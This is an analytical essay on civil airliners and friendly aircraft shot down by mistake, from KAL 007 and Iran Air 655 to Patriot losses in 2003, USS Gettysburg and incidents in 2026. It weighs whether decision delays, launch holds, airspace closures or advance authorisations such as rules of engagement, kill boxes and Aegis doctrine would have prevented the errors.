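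The mistake also persisted after the engagement, when Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's investigation contradicted all three claims. But Fogarty was investigating his own service, and he examined the decision to send the ship less closely than the last seven minutes of the engagement.

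### Ukraine International 752, 2020

On the morning of 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq during the night, and its forces expected a counterstrike. The unit used a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

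The military had raised its alert level at about 4 a.m. and taken over clearing civil flights, according to World of Aviation. It cleared flight 752 at 6:10. The Boeing 737 took off at 6:12, and the air-defence operator fired at 6:14:41. According to Iranian investigators, he had first seen the target about 45 seconds earlier.

The crew had recently moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north. According to Janes (2020), an aircraft leaving the airport to the south-east therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west. The operator took it for a cruise missile. The unit tried to report it to the air-defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detection, but the centre did not receive the message.

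That left at least 15 seconds between the call and the launch. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said a few days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. The accounts are roughly consistent if Hajizadeh meant the time after the failed call. Neither shows that the operator had to fire when those seconds ran out.

The operator who shot down UIA Flight 752 was not authorised to fire. Iranian investigators, quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*, explained that an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order to fire was required to hold fire. The rule meant that someone above him had to approve a launch, but the equipment evidently let him launch without that approval.

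The military already had the information that would have saved the passengers, but the operator had no working link to it. The military had cleared the flight four minutes before the unit tried to report it. A military coordination centre also had access to civil radar and the flight's details, according to *Command and Control Failures*, part of a study that the Canadian government commissioned because many victims had ties to Canada.

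Iran's investigators mainly blamed the operator. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the Canadian government's Forensic Team, also blamed the command above him and argued that his superiors should have noticed a 105-degree alignment error. Nine other flights had left the same airport earlier, and they probably would have appeared in the wrong place too. Comparing where one of them appeared with the known position of the runway could have exposed the error before the crew had to make any decision. The team didn't have full access to Iranian evidence, but its criticism is persuasive because so many failures were outside the operator's control.

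It is less clear why the call failed. The Forensic Team found no evidence of jamming and suggested that the network or the people handling messages might have been overloaded. If so, a rule requiring every unit to call for approval could have added to the load.

Five more seconds would not have repaired the link, and the record gives little reason to think that 30 would have helped. According to Gulf News' *Iran*, the operator fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first, so he watched the same target for another half-minute and fired again, still without an order. This is imperfect evidence about the effect of a pause before the first shot, because by then he had committed himself and believed he was under attack.

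Waiting two minutes might have given the operator enough time to recognise that the aircraft was not a cruise missile. Cruise missiles normally fly low, so the aircraft would have become harder to mistake for one as it climbed away from the airport. The operator might also have queried its transponder. The Forensic Team noted that certain versions of his system can do this, though that does not establish that his could. But an operator who expects a missile to hit within seconds will not willingly wait two minutes. An accurate radar direction or an answer from the coordination centre would have removed his reason to hurry.

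### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024

On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

Kazakhstan's preliminary investigation found that something struck the Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft twice in quick succession at 05:13 UTC, as it was about to land, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakhstan investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). A year later, investigators attributed the damage to "warhead elements" but said they could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

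Vladimir Putin telephoned Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, three days after the crash and apologised for the "tragic incident", but he did not accept Russian responsibility until October 2025. He then said that Russian forces had launched two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that the missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft because of a technical malfunction, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. He also promised to punish anyone responsible, but Russian investigators later closed their criminal case.

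On 15 April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that included compensation for the Azerbaijan Airlines crash. OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* translated their joint statement as attributing the crash to an "unintentional strike by an air defence system" in Russian airspace. Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026) translated the same words as the "unintended operation" of such a system. The first wording fits a crew firing at the wrong aircraft, but the second could also mean that the equipment failed, and the statement does not settle which happened.

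Kazakhstan's investigation was still open at the start of May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026), and no final report has been published since. Neither government has published when the air-defence crew first tracked the aircraft, what its displays showed or who authorised the launch. The public record gives times to the minute only for the hits, so outsiders cannot calculate the decision window.

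If Putin's explanation is right, the air defence crew never chose the airliner as a target, so a pause to identify the drones would have helped only by giving the airliner time to fly clear. Two missiles would be very unlikely to go astray separately and explode beside the same aircraft, although a single fault in the system that guided both could explain it. If the crew instead mistook the airliner for a drone, a five-second pause would probably have achieved little. Thirty seconds could have been enough to ask the airport what was on approach, if the crew had a direct line to it.

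### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

Soviet commanders had far more time with Korean Air Lines 007. The Boeing 747 was flying from Alaska to Seoul on 1 September 1983 when it drifted off course and crossed the Kamchatka peninsula. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reopened its investigation in 1993 after Russia handed over the flight recorders and Soviet recordings. They showed that Soviet radar had picked up the aircraft at 15:51 UTC. A fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island at 18:26, killing all 269 people on board.

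An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka earlier that night, and Soviet officers believed they were tracking it or another like it. One general said they should find out whether the intruder was civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov, on Sakhalin, replied that an aircraft that had flown over Kamchatka could not be civilian. Two and a half hours of tracking had strengthened his belief without testing it, because a lost airliner would have followed the same route.

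The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, came close enough to see the aircraft's flashing lights. He fired warning bursts from his cannon, but without tracer rounds, which would have been visible in the dark. Nobody called the airliner on the international emergency frequency. Years later, Osipovich told interviewers that he had seen rows of windows and recognised the aircraft as a civilian type, but had not told his controllers because they had not asked. His memory may have changed over the years, but ICAO's investigators also found that Soviet forces had not made a thorough effort to identify the aircraft, even though some of those involved still had doubts about what it was.

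Soviet forces spent most of the two and a half hours tracking and chasing the airliner. Fighters failed to intercept it over Kamchatka, and by the time Osipovich reached it, it was about to leave Soviet airspace again. Commanders then hurried to decide in the few minutes left before they lost it.

In the case of KAL 007, another two minutes would have added little more than one per cent to the time available. The delay might have saved the passengers by letting the aircraft cross the border, but the commanders would have considered that a failure. To identify the aircraft better, they needed to order a specific check, such as having the fighter pilot fly alongside and describe what he saw, or calling the aircraft on the emergency frequency. Either would have taken up little of the time available. KAL 007 is strong evidence that time alone does not prevent such errors, but it does not show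 that extra time is useless to a crew that has a check to carry out and no time to do it.

### Closing the airspace

A government can also protect airliners by keeping them away from missile units. Passengers have to wait at the gate, but the operator does not need extra seconds to recognise an airliner, so the unit can fire as quickly as before.

Tehran's airport was a good candidate for closure. More than two hours passed between the higher alert and flight 752's take-off, and the US aviation authority had already barred American airlines from Iranian airspace that night. Iran let flights continue and relied on military clearance to keep them safe. Its final report, quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, conceded that these "mitigating measures and defense layers" had failed. Closing the airport would have protected the passengers despite the misaligned radar and broken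 link.

Closure has to come early, however, because an airliner at 800 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half minutes to fly 100 kilometres, far longer than most air-defence crews have to decide. Aliyev complained in January 2025 that Russia had closed the airspace around Grozny only after the missiles had hit the plane. Closing it when the drones first appeared would have helped even if Putin is right about a malfunction, as long as the airliner had time to turn away.

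Closing airspace costs much more when a war lasts for years. Civil air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters in 1988, and Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week. Fogarty proposed separating aircraft by height instead. Airliners would climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, so that ships could treat anything at that height as harmless. Iran Air 655 was cleared only to 14,000 feet. The rule would have lengthened short flights like this one, but it would have given ships' crews a sign they could read in a second or two. An attacker could fly at the same height to pass as an airliner, but would have to descend to drop unguided bombs accurately.

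Airspace restrictions can also make a lost airliner look more suspicious. Korean Air Lines 007 was in forbidden airspace, and Soviet officers treated its presence there as proof that it was not civilian. A force that closes its airspace therefore still needs a way to check aircraft that stray into it, by radio or with a fighter. Closure reduces the average time needed per target, but it may put the rare airliner that misses the order in greater danger.

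The table compares the four cases. Its answers about additional time are judgments, and those for Azerbaijan Airlines are the least certain.

| | Iran Air 655 | Ukraine International 752 | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Korean Air Lines 007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track to firing | About 7 minutes | About 45 seconds | Not public | About 2 hours 35 minutes |
| What the crew or command believed | An F-14 was descending to attack | A cruise missile was approaching | They were firing at drones, according to Putin | An American reconnaissance aircraft had intruded |
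| What the sensors showed | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | A target in the wrong direction | Not public | A large aircraft with flashing lights |
| Main check that failed or that nobody made | Reading the altitude; calling air traffic control | Aligning the radar; reaching the coordination centre | Not public | Close visual identification; an emergency radio call |
| Who held authority | The captain, with headquarters' agreement | The coordination centre, but the operator fired without it | Not public | Commanders on the ground |
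| Five more seconds | Only if someone read the altitude | No | Probably not | No |
| Thirty more seconds | Perhaps, with a call to the Sides | Probably not without a working link | Perhaps, with a line to the airport | No |
| 120 more seconds | Probably, if they came early enough | Perhaps, as the aircraft kept climbing | Perhaps, for the same reason | Only by letting the aircraft leave |
| What else would have helped | More distance from the airfield; a height rule for airliners | A closed airport; a launch lock | Earlier closure of the airspace | An order to identify the aircraft before firing |

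## Friendly aircraft shot down, and the holds that followed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British aircraft by mistake. Commanders added a hold to prevent another loss, but an officer released it without realising that a Patriot battery would then fire, and the battery shot down a US Navy jet.

### The Tornado

Patriot can fire automatically or, in its semi-automatic mode, wait for an operator's approval. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, but its automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement.

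When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to trust it. The Army then trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

In March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot units had no orders to shoot at aircraft, but they could fire at such a missile in self-defence. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

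British investigators concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting alone would have given the crew better evidence, unlike on the Vincennes, where it brought only false reports. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had not prepared them for false alarms.

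It is unclear how long they would have needed to wait. A ten-second hold would have used a sixth of their minute, and they would probably still have had time to respond to a real missile. Waiting the full minute would have left them undefended. The error also had other causes, as The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, stresses in its account.

### A second look that fired the missile

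After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could fire, according to Hawley. Crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still classify tracks and select targets, but it could not launch a missile until somebody made a launcher ready.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for an operator's approval |
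| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

In early April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared in case he decided to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

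The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Both modes looked the same while the launchers were on standby, so he could have stayed mistaken until he gave the order even if everything was working properly. The hold formally did its job, because a person made the decision. But he had decided only to get ready, and in automatic mode his order also allowed the launchers to fire.

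A hold works only if the person who releases it knows what the release does. In this case, preparing to fire and approving the shot should have been separate actions. The batteries could have switched to semi-automatic mode before readying their launchers. If the missile had been real, the second approval would have delayed the shot by a few seconds. A warning that a target was already waiting for a launcher might have been enough.

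Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board found enough evidence to have done so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F/A-18, since the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile. His view seems fairer, because the director had only the missile's short flight to discover that the battery had fired and that the track was false.

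### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board concluded that they intercepted eight and probably intercepted the ninth.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The two wrong engagements amount to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) points out that they were also 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units. The rates differ so much because hostile tracks were so rare.

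A check that prevented both wrong shots but lowered the chance of each real interception by ten percentage points would have let through about one more missile on average. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on where the missile landed and what it carried, and the coalition feared chemical warheads. A check limited to anti-radiation missiles would not have weakened ballistic missile defence and might have saved the Tornado, though not the F/A-18.

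Identification equipment was another serious weakness. Military aircraft carry an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted version, Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Links between air-defence systems were also poor, and a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion.

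In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. A hold on Patriot launches would not have prevented this attack.

The evidence supports different main causes for the two losses. Haste contributed most directly to the loss of the Tornado, since a short delay would probably have corrected its classification. The main cause of the F/A-18's loss was a failure of coordination between the command post and the batteries, in addition to a false missile track. Better IFF could have helped protect the Tornado, but it is less certain that it would have prevented the shot at the false track.

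### What the Army changed

After the second loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' *engagement authority*, the right to approve a given strike. Crews then needed specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war.

Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and no further ballistic missiles needed stopping, so the record can't show whether the new rule prevented mistakes or would have let an attack through. The rule also depended on communications. A battery that lost its link had to hold fire, which would protect friendly aircraft but could lead to the deaths of the people it was defending. According to Hawley, the Air Force still approved every Patriot shot in 2017.

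Within a few months of the losses, the Army acknowledged in a briefing that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. It also called for better direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over major actions.

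In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked for help with a problem he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Researchers at Hawley's laboratory examined the losses for him. The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and included similar incidents in its training. To counter automation bias, instructors taught crews to question the computer's classification.

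Hawley thought these changes fell short. The Army had not lengthened training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he had a view to defend, but the Army's own board also criticised "rote drills" in the earlier training.

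He would still keep the automatic mode for large salvos of ballistic missiles. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, likewise wants Congress to require five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal engagements but exempt time-critical defensive systems. That exemption would probably cover Patriot against ballistic missiles. If it covered everything Patriot fires at, it would also include the Tornado's case, where a delay would probably have worked.

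### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

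The strike group had attacked targets in Yemen the previous evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had at times left sailors only seconds to decide, so a crew that believed a cruise missile was close had good reason to fear pausing.

Navy investigators still found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (quoted in Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025), and did not treat lack of time as the main cause. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025).

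Much of the equipment for telling friend from enemy was unreliable that night. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, but the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on a surveillance aircraft overhead was also having problems.

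Coordination was even worse. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. Some of its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates challenging a decision they think is wrong.

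A pause would probably have helped if someone had used it to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. The jets were also preparing to land, so their speed and course might soon have made them look less like missiles. If the target had been a subsonic cruise missile, it would have come about three kilometres closer during a ten-second question. The crew would have had time to ask if they had detected it at 30 kilometres, but full radar coverage returned late, which may have left them with less time. The public version of the investigation is too heavily redacted to show whether they had enough.

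The two launches came about a minute apart. Someone had already called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, according to Air Force Times, but the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. A mandatory wait between launches would have given him a better chance to stop it, but if the targets had really been two missiles, the wait would have exposed the ship to the second.

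The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. A captain could therefore have checked his IFF display carefully and still been misled.

### Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

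After early suspicion of ground-based missiles, people familiar with the incident soon pointed to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before.

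A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly answer, fly close enough to see the aircraft. He inferred from the crews' survival that heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If he is right, the Kuwaiti pilot was probably in a good position to look more closely. But the Journal's source said the American jets were flying toward the Kuwaitis when radar detected them, which would have left less time to do so.

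Haste, together with a failure to complete the identification steps, is a plausible main cause. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on or whether anyone had told the pilot to expect them, so faulty equipment or poor coordination may have mattered more. A minute spent on visual identification would probably have saved all three aircraft. If they had been Iranian bombers flying at 250 metres a second, they would have come 15 kilometres closer to their target in that minute, which is a serious risk near a base but a smaller one farther out.

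### Lasers on the Texas border, 2026

In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso, Texas, reportedly fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at what they took for a smugglers' drone and hit a party balloon. Aviation authorities briefly closed the airspace over the city amid a dispute about whether the laser was safe to use near airliners. Later that month, members of Congress said the military had shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas.

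Poor coordination appears to have been the main failure in the second incident, since the agency flying the drone could have told the military where it was. The balloon was misidentified, and a camera or a longer look at how it drifted might have revealed the mistake. Public accounts do not establish how long either crew had watched its target.

A 30-second pause would have put the defenders at little risk if the supposed drones were only carrying out surveillance. Pausing would be riskier with an armed drone diving at troops, but a crew can shorten the check when a drone turns toward people. For the border agency's drone, a shared list of flights would have been more useful than a timer, because a crew that does not know its own government is flying there can watch for half a minute and still mistake the drone for an intruder.

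## Deciding in advance: rules of engagement, approved target lists and kill boxes

A shared list of flights helps a crew because somebody compiled it before the crew had to decide anything. Armed forces also make much larger decisions in advance. Ministers, commanders and lawyers settle, sometimes months ahead, what a crew may attack and on what conditions, so the crew only has to judge whether the object in front of it meets those conditions. This deliberation uses none of the crew's time to decide, but it may be out of date by the time somebody fires.

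### Five kinds of standing permission

Rules of engagement are the broadest kind of advance decision. American rules let a crew defend itself against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). If the government has declared an enemy force hostile, crews may also attack its members whatever they are doing. The crew then doesn't have to judge the target's conduct, which is the hardest question, but still has to establish who the target is.

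Hostile intent leaves much more to the crew's judgment. Staff can list signs of it beforehand, such as turning toward a ship, switching on a fire-control radar or ignoring warnings, but an innocent aircraft may show some of them, as Iran Air 655 did. The captain of the Vincennes held fire when the aircraft reached the distance at which his ship had told headquarters it would engage, so a preset criterion need not remove a commander's discretion.

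*Weapons control status* is a standing order to air-defence units. A unit under "weapons free" may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. A unit under "weapons tight" may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and one under "weapons hold" may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. The status matters most when identification fails. If one in ten unidentified aircraft is hostile, a unit that fires at all of them is wrong nine times out of ten, while a unit under "weapons tight" may let the one attacker through.

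Target lists deal with particular places. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes NATO's procedure as a series of filters. Member governments decide what kinds of targets the staff may consider. Staff then locate and describe each candidate, check that the intelligence is accurate and current, and ask whether an attack would be lawful. Approved targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if forces may attack them only under certain conditions. A no-strike list protects places such as hospitals and embassies. Commanders rank the approved targets, staff assess the expected harm to civilians, and the attacking units receive a prioritised list.

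Before firing, those units must still confirm that the object is the one on the list. This check means little for a weapon that flies to coordinates, because a bomber crew dropping satellite-guided bombs at night, or a ship's crew launching a Tomahawk, usually cannot see the building. They can confirm only that they have entered the listed coordinates correctly, not what now stands there.

A *kill box* is an area of ground and the airspace above it, usually taken from a standard map grid, where aircraft may attack ground targets without clearing each attack with the headquarters that set up the box. In American practice, a blue kill box is for attacks from the air, and artillery needs separate clearance to fire into it. A purple kill box also allows artillery and rocket fire, with height limits or other measures to protect the aircraft. The colours govern coordination between friendly forces.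 A kill box does not make everything inside it a lawful target, so crews must still identify each target and obey the rules of engagement.

Aegis doctrine settings are conditions, set in advance, under which the ship's computer engages a track. A crew might set it to engage any track that is flying below 100 metres, closing at more than 250 metres a second and giving no friendly transponder reply. In automatic mode, the computer applies these conditions as written, even to a track whose odd behaviour might make a human crew hesitate. A friendly jet with a broken transponder could meet all three conditions.

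| Device | Who decides | What the shooter still judges | How the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | Whether this target meets the rule | Somebody amends the rules |
| Weapons control status | The air-defence commander | Whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile | A new order |
| Target list | Commanders, with governments for sensitive targets | Whether the object is the listed one, if the crew can see it | Staff remove the target |
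| Kill box | The headquarters responsible for the area | Identity, lawfulness and nearby civilians | At a set time, or earlier if headquarters closes it |
| Aegis doctrine | The ship's captain | In automatic mode, only whether to intervene | The crew switch it off |

Kill boxes routinely come with an end time. The other permissions can stay in force until somebody thinks to change them.

### The minutes saved

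Suppose a pilot sees what looks like a missile launcher, and identifying and attacking it takes six minutes. Without a kill box, he must first call headquarters, where staff check for friendly troops, consult the no-strike list and clear the attack. This adds 12 minutes. If launchers leave at random after 30 minutes on average, 82 per cent are still there after six minutes and 55 per cent after 18. An open kill box therefore prevents 27 in every hundred launchers from escaping.

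The call may also prevent mistakes, because someone looking at a different screen may notice that a suspected launcher is a lorry. Suppose that ten of every hundred suspected launchers are parked lorries, and that half of these are recognised during the call. With the open box, pilots hit about 74 launchers and all ten lorries. With the call, they hit about 49 launchers and five lorries. The open box therefore leads to about 24 more launchers being hit, but also five more lorries, which may have people in them.

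The pilot could also use part of the time saved to take a longer look at the target. If five extra minutes of looking caught as many lorries as the call did, pilots in the open box would hit 62 launchers and five lorries. That is more launchers than with the call, and the same number of lorries hit by mistake. However, a second look by the same pilot may be less independent than a look by somebody at headquarters.

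In air defence, a preset order may be the only way to include a senior commander's judgment. A crew that detects an attack drone at 12 kilometres has 200 seconds to respond, which is ample time for a one-minute call to headquarters. If the drone stays hidden until it is 4 kilometres away, the crew has only 40 seconds, too little for the call.

### Whether early judgment is still judgment

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that whoever verifies a target and starts an attack must have enough time to deliberate. Nobody can deliberate during an engagement that runs faster than human thought, so Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes deliberating beforehand. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record what doctors should do once they can no longer decide for themselves.

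Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, in which commanders would authorise beforehand what an autonomous system may do. They would first get to know the system through trials, exercises and simulation. A simulator could slow down countermeasures that act too fast to follow, and speed up an undersea patrol on which little happens for weeks. The commanders would then answer for what the system did under the directive. Devitt offers a method for drawing up these directives but leaves open the legal limits for each weapon.

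Her analogy is weakest when the directive turns out not to fit the circumstances. A patient who writes a poor directive mostly bears the consequences himself, and his family may be able to tell the doctors that things have changed. The people near a target never agreed to the directive, and nobody can intervene for them unless an operator is watching and can stop the weapon.

Burak Oktenli makes a related case in *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 RUSI guest commentary. His model is Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, in which seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs in about 25 minutes. Planners had chosen the targets, the weapon and the number of bombs for each site long before take-off, after years of tests. Oktenli concedes that this was a scripted strike on a few closely watched sites and that most combat can't be scripted. He asks only that every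 operation, however fast, include a point that others can inspect, at which somebody used real authority and confirmed that the data were current. Allies need such a point too, because a national commander can refuse to take part in a strike only if he has time to see what it is.

That narrower demand is reasonable, but one night of successful strikes on bunkers is weak evidence for it. The planners could decide early because the facts they relied on were unlikely to change before the bombs fell.

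Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack, and settling which specific person or object to attack. Planners can complete all four in advance for a known bunker, but if their instruction is "launchers in this valley", they can't complete the last until somebody or something finds a launcher. Sari concludes that an operator cannot fully discharge the duty when switching on an autonomous weapon that will search for its own targets. By his account, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must discharge it before launch. That would rule out many such weapons if Sari is right about what the duty involves.

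The same difficulty affects the weighing of civilian deaths, because nobody can say how many people will be near a launcher that has yet to be found. A general permission can require a pilot to hold fire if he sees civilians, but someone must still check whether any are there. A pilot in a kill box can check and then complete the judgment himself, whereas a weapon that only matches shapes to a profile may not be able to.

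Judgments made in advance therefore deserve the most trust when the target is a fixed building that planners have had time to study. The bombings of an embassy in Belgrade and a school in Minab are hard tests of this claim, because both hit fixed buildings.

### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about twenty. According to the American government, the intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency some 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target and estimated its position from its street address and the way houses were numbered on nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

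That July the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the databases used to check targets were also wrong, because they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Nobody in the review noticed either error.

More reviewers would probably not have helped if they had all checked the same databases, which showed no embassy at the chosen spot. Someone who had been to the embassy, as many diplomats in Belgrade had, could have corrected the mistake at once. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and said so beforehand, but the attack went ahead. A rule suspending approval until someone had resolved the doubt would have done little harm, because the building would still have been there the following night.

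China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident, and the account above comes from American officials explaining their own failure. If it is accurate, the target's location was wrong from the start and only the no-strike data was out of date. An expiry date on the embassy's database entry would then have been more useful than one on the approval to bomb the agency.

### The school in Minab

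On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). There is no final count, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

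The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was once inside its perimeter. In a study Livingstone cites, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

The most authoritative published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission that reported in September 2026. Its standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission attributed the strike to American forces and found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes. The mission concluded that failing to update the intelligence and verify the target was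 reckless, and that the attack was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also found that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base does not explain the deaths. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US State Department dismissed it.

The Pentagon has its own investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the results, and outsiders know of them only from officials who spoke anonymously.

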